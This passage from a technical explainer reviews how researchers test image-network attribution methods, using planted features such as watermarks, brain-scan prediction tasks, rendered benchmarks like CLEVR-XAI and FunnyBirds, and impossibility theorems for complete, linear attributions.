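Researchers can run removal and randomisation tests without knowing the correct attribution scores. They can also create a case in which they know the answer by planting a feature, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of dogs. They train a network on this data and check whether the attribution highlights the watermark. They also train a control network on data in which the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs. If the watermark stands out in the heatmaps of both networks, a user can't tell from the heatmaps which network depends on it.

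### Showing that the network relies on the feature

Planting a feature doesn't ensure that the network uses it. A network may recognise dogs by their ears and ignore the watermark, and a heatmap that leaves out the watermark is then correct. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of reliance, which they can get in several ways:

- Break the link between the feature and the class in the test images. If the network does worse, it was using the feature. This measures reliance on average, so the network may still ignore the feature in some images.
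- Remove the feature from all the images and train a new network. If the new network learns nothing, the rest of the image is not enough, so any network that predicts well must use the feature.
- Remove the feature from one image and record the change in the output. This tests a single prediction, but the network should have seen images without the feature during training.

A network can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to the answer on its own, which statisticians call a suppressor. Suppose x1 is a signal plus a disturbance, x2 is the disturbance alone, and the network computes x1 − x2 to recover the signal. If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. IG with a zero baseline gives the scores 3 and −2. The score for x2 correctly describes the network, since setting x2 to zero would raise the output to 3. But x2 alone carries no information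 about the signal, so counting every score on it as an error tests whether attributions find informative features rather than the features the network uses.

### Brain scans

Networks can estimate a person's age from a brain scan, and researchers use attributions to see which regions make a patient's brain look older. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared these attributions for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for matched healthy people. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation suggested that the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, mattered more to the predicted age in patients than in healthy people. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and gradient × input suggested that they mattered less. The heatmaps alone could not show which methods were right.

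To find out which methods to trust, the researchers built prediction tasks in which they knew the relevant region. They used scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and left the images unaltered. Instead, they changed the quantity that the network had to predict. The raw volume of a brain structure is a poor choice, because it varies with head size and age, and a network could estimate it from other parts of the brain. The researchers therefore summarised the measurements of other regions with principal components, used these to predict the volume, and kept only what was left over:

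```
corrected volume = raw volume − the part predictable from other regions
```

They did the same for the thickness, area or brightness of other structures, ten targets in all. They then trained networks on scans with the target region blanked out. The share of variation that the network could predict (R²) fell from 0.88 to 0.03 for the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, and from 0.74 to 0 for the brightness of the pallidum. It fell less for the brain stem, from 0.77 to 0.31. The paper gives the extra margin around the blanked region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. The discrepancy matters because the measure of false positives below assumes that nothing useful lies more than 20 mm from the target.

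For LRP, Siegel and colleagues used Zennit with four sets of rules. Each set used the ε rule in the last layer and either the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) or the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. Two of the sets used the flat rule in the first layer instead. They prepared the networks with Zennit's canonizer for ResNets. For SmoothGrad, they averaged the gradients over 20 noisy copies of each input. They did not test IG.

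They took absolute values, smoothed the maps slightly and discarded everything below the 99th percentile. A false positive was a score more than 2 cm outside the target that exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores within that distance. The table shows how often this happened:

| Target | αβ | αβ, flat first layer | Positive-only | Positive-only, flat first layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
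| Pallidum, brightness | 28% | 11% | 45% | 25% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 48% | 26% | 40% | 30% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 53% | 29% | 59% | 38% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 68% | 41% | 72% | 44% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 98% | 86% | 99% | 94% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 83% | 63% | 86% | 73% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 32% | 26% | 35% | 23% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 22% | 8% | 15% | 9% | 2% |

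The flat rule reduced false positives for every target. It lowered the average from 54% to 36% with the αβ rule and from 56% to 42% with the positive-only rule, but SmoothGrad averaged 4%. SmoothGrad also ranked the target among the three most relevant regions in at least 99% of cases for all eight targets. Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, did so in 0% to 84% of cases.

Results were similar for tasks with more than one relevant region. In one kind of task, the network had to detect an artificial disease that combined a high value in one region with a low value in another. In another, it had to predict the volume of white-matter lesions, and the researchers compared the heatmaps with each person's lesions. Results were also similar with a second architecture, DenseNet-121.

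Siegel and colleagues attribute LRP's poor results on brain scans to its rule sets, which researchers developed for photographs. They ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from ImageNet and measured how much of the relevance lay on the labelled object. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing worse. Gradient × input, which amounts to LRP's basic rule, did well on the brain scans, so the researchers fault the rule sets and not LRP as a whole.

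They suggest three mechanisms. The αβ and positive-only rules may pull relevance towards sharp edges, such as the boundary between fluid and tissue. These rules also give less weight to negative contributions, which may help to locate an object in a photograph but can mislead when the network predicts a number. Finally, unusually bright or dark areas may amplify the relevance in the same places. The study does not separate these effects.

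One objection is that some relevance outside the target would be faithful. The corrected volume is the raw volume minus what the other regions predict, so a good network has to use those regions as suppressors. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that explanations in medicine should highlight the region directly related to the target. That is a reasonable aim for someone looking for a brain region, though it means that a low false-positive rate does not by itself prove faithfulness. Even so, it is hard to see why other regions should outrank almost everything near the target in 98% of cases.

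### Watermarks and brightness

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions highlight a feature because it helps the network or because it stands out in the image. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels, and made three versions of the data. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five data splits and five random starting points.

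The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs. Each figure is the percentage chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
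| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 in the first row confirms that these networks relied on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then explained the predictions for every test image twice, with and without the watermark. They used Captum's default settings for IG and for LRP with the ε rule, and Zennit for the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. To measure the emphasis on the watermark, they divided the average absolute score of its pixels by the average for the whole image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that it has about 24% of the total. As a control, they applied an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and does not involve a network. For cats with the watermark, the average ratios were:

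| Watermarks in training | IG | LRP, ε rule | LRP, αβ rule | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| Half of each | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| None | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.18 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the ratios for IG and LRP lay between 0.99 and 1.19. The presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio for IG, 67% for the ε rule and 54% for the αβ rule. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been informative explained only 2% to 3%. This difference was consistent, but far too small for a user to recognise from one heatmap. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most emphasis.

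A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with lightness as one of the three input channels. In one version of the data, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on it scored 96.8 on similar images, but only 64.3 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Again, the attributions were similar whichever data the network had learned from. With IG and both LRP rules, the lightness channel got more of the relevance in bright images and less in dark ones.

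Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out in the image. They call for re-examining earlier successes, including the discovery of the copyright tag in the horse pictures. The copyright tag finding has other support, however, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images and saw the predictions change.

The choice of baseline explains part of the effect. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, the watermark's ratio under the ε rule fell below its level without the watermark. With IG, the ratio fell for networks trained on watermarked images and barely changed for the others. Captum's default baseline for IG is zero, so the inversion replaced a black baseline with a white one. IG multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the input and the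 baseline, and a pale watermark is far from black but close to white. The ε rule behaves similarly, because with a small ε it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. A user who compared results from black and white baselines would notice the problem. The αβ rule still emphasised the watermark after the inversion, which suggests that it responds more to edges.

The study is strong evidence that a highlighted feature need not be informative about the class, but weaker evidence that the attributions misdescribe the network. The performance of networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their output, and an attribution should show that. Performance hardly changed for networks that saw the watermark on half of each class, but the measure of attribution to the watermark uses absolute values, so positive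 and negative scores within it do not cancel. These networks may also have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it, which would make it a suppressor.

The study is also limited in scope, because it used one type of network for each experiment and default settings throughout. The watermark networks contained batch normalisation layers. Clark and colleagues do not describe merging these layers, and leaving them unmerged can affect the αβ scores.

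### Benchmarks made of rendered scenes

Earlier benchmarks avoid some of these problems by generating the images from scratch. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes. The 10,000 pictures each show three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. There are 39,761 simple questions, each about the attributes of one object, and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several objects. The program that generates the questions also records which objects matter, so the researchers know where the relevance should lie. Their main measures are the share of relevance on those objects, which Siegel and colleagues also used, and a similar measure based on ranks.

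The design of the task provides the evidence that the network relies on the right object. The background is the same in every picture, so the network can't get the answer from it. The questions also control for salience. An edge filter would highlight every object in a picture and give the same map for every question about it, while a good attribution has to pick out the right object each time. The design can't rule out that the network also uses some of the other objects, for example to check that it has found the right one.

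In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested directly which parts of an image a network relies on. They designed 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and rendered 50,000 training and 500 test images. Because they built each bird from parts, they could render the same scene without one of them, such as the beak. The training images included birds with missing parts, which answers the usual objection to removal tests, that the network may simply be reacting to an unfamiliar image.

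Hesse and colleagues use the drop in the output after removing each part as the correct answer. One of their tests correlates these drops with the scores that an explanation gives to the parts. Another allows for a network that may need only some of the parts. If the beak and the tail are enough to identify a species, an explanation that highlights just those two gets the full score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes that the parts act separately, which may not be true of the real network.

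The four designs reward different things:

| Study | Evidence that the network relies on the answer | What a good attribution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | networks trained without the region fail | place its highest scores in or near one brain region |
| Clark and colleagues | performance falls when the watermark stops indicating the class | emphasise the watermark more when it is informative |
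| Arras and colleagues | the background carries no information | pick out the object that the question concerns |
| Hesse and colleagues | removing a part changes the output | score the parts in line with the effects of removing them |

A method can therefore do well in one study and badly in another without either study being wrong. The ImageNet comparison showed that rules favouring edges and positive evidence suit photographs in which the answer is an object with a clear outline. The same rules did badly when the answer was a faint difference in the thickness of a brain region. Settings also affect the results. The flat rule alone removed about a third of the αβ rule's false positives on brain scans, and inverting the colours reversed some of the watermark results. For a new kind of data, planting a feature in that data is a better way to choose a method than relying on a ranking from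 photographs.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

Experiments like these concern particular networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to all methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, as IG and SHAP do. This form of linearity requires that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

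The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk. The user sees the attributions and applies any decision rule to them. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rule is right in each of the two cases, and both refer to the worst possible model. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule can do better:

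```
sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1
```

This assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the possible models include functions that bend freely outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

The main idea of the proof fits into an example with one feature. Take the input z = 1, the baseline 0 and these two models:

```
rising:   f(z) = z
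falling:  f(z) = (11/9)·z − (20/9)·ReLU(z − 0.9)
```

Both models equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. There is only one feature, so completeness forces its score to be 1 in both models, even though between 0.9 and 1.1 the first model rises with slope 1 and the second falls with slope −1. By linearity, the score stays the same if the input has other features that neither model uses. Conversely, two models can be identical near the input and get different scores because they differ at the baseline.

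In the earlier example of the small network, IG with the baseline (0, 3) gave x1 a score of 1.25 at the input (1, 2), although raising x1 slightly from there lowers the output. So a positive score does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output. A feature with a score of zero can also still affect the output.

Since the theorem is about the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical models. For the family f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples per dataset, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature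 at all. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range.

SHAP and IG, which was run with 20 steps and two baselines, performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, all the methods performed close to chance, but this was a harsh test because each question concerned a single pixel.

The theorem does not make IG's scores wrong. A score of 1 means that moving from the baseline to the input raises the output by 1, which is true in both one-feature models. The mistake is to read a contribution as a slope, as in the investment example at the start.

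There are also ways around the assumptions. A baseline inside the neighbourhood violates the first. With a baseline of 0.95, the scores in the example are 0.05 and −0.05, which reveal the direction. The second assumption matters less if the model is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, because the score is then close to the slope times the distance, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed. Trained networks may bend less than the worst case allows, but a user would have to check this for each network.

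LRP is not generally complete, and its scores depend on how the network is built, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Where the ε rule equals gradient × input, dividing a feature's score by its value gives the gradient. The positive-only rule is a poor guide to whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output, because it never gives a negative score when the inputs and output are positive.

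Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, in which the user defines the question and then queries the model until the answer is clear. They prove that random queries can detect whether a feature matters if the output cannot change faster than some known rate. Suppose that rate is 1, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. According to their formula, five queries detect such an effect with 92% probability. For ten features together, such as the pixels of a small watermark, the user needs about 20,000 queries. Direct queries are therefore practical for a few features but not for whole images, unless the user groups the pixels.

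If two columns of a table are almost identical, one network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each network must then change when someone retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlation no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores. The proof is machine-checked in the proof assistant Lean. Averaging the attributions of several networks makes the scores more stable and treats the correlated features equally, but the ranking is then no longer complete within the correlated group.

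### People looking for a planted fault

Researchers can also use planted features to test whether explanations help people. Hesse and colleagues point out that a person cannot judge directly whether an explanation of a complex network is correct, and that user studies are costly and subject to human biases. When researchers plant a fault, they know the answer and can count how often people find it.

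Achtibat and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a black border had influenced a prediction. Some predictions depended on the border and others did not, so the shares of correct answers for the two kinds add up to 1 for someone who guesses, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The total was 1.62 for concept relevance propagation, 1.28 for Grad-CAM and 1.04 for IG.

Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps found the border fairly often, but they also blamed it in 47% of cases where it played no part. A study that included only faulty predictions would not have revealed these false alarms. The watermark results suggest that false alarms could be common in practice, because the mark stood out even in networks that had learned nothing from it.
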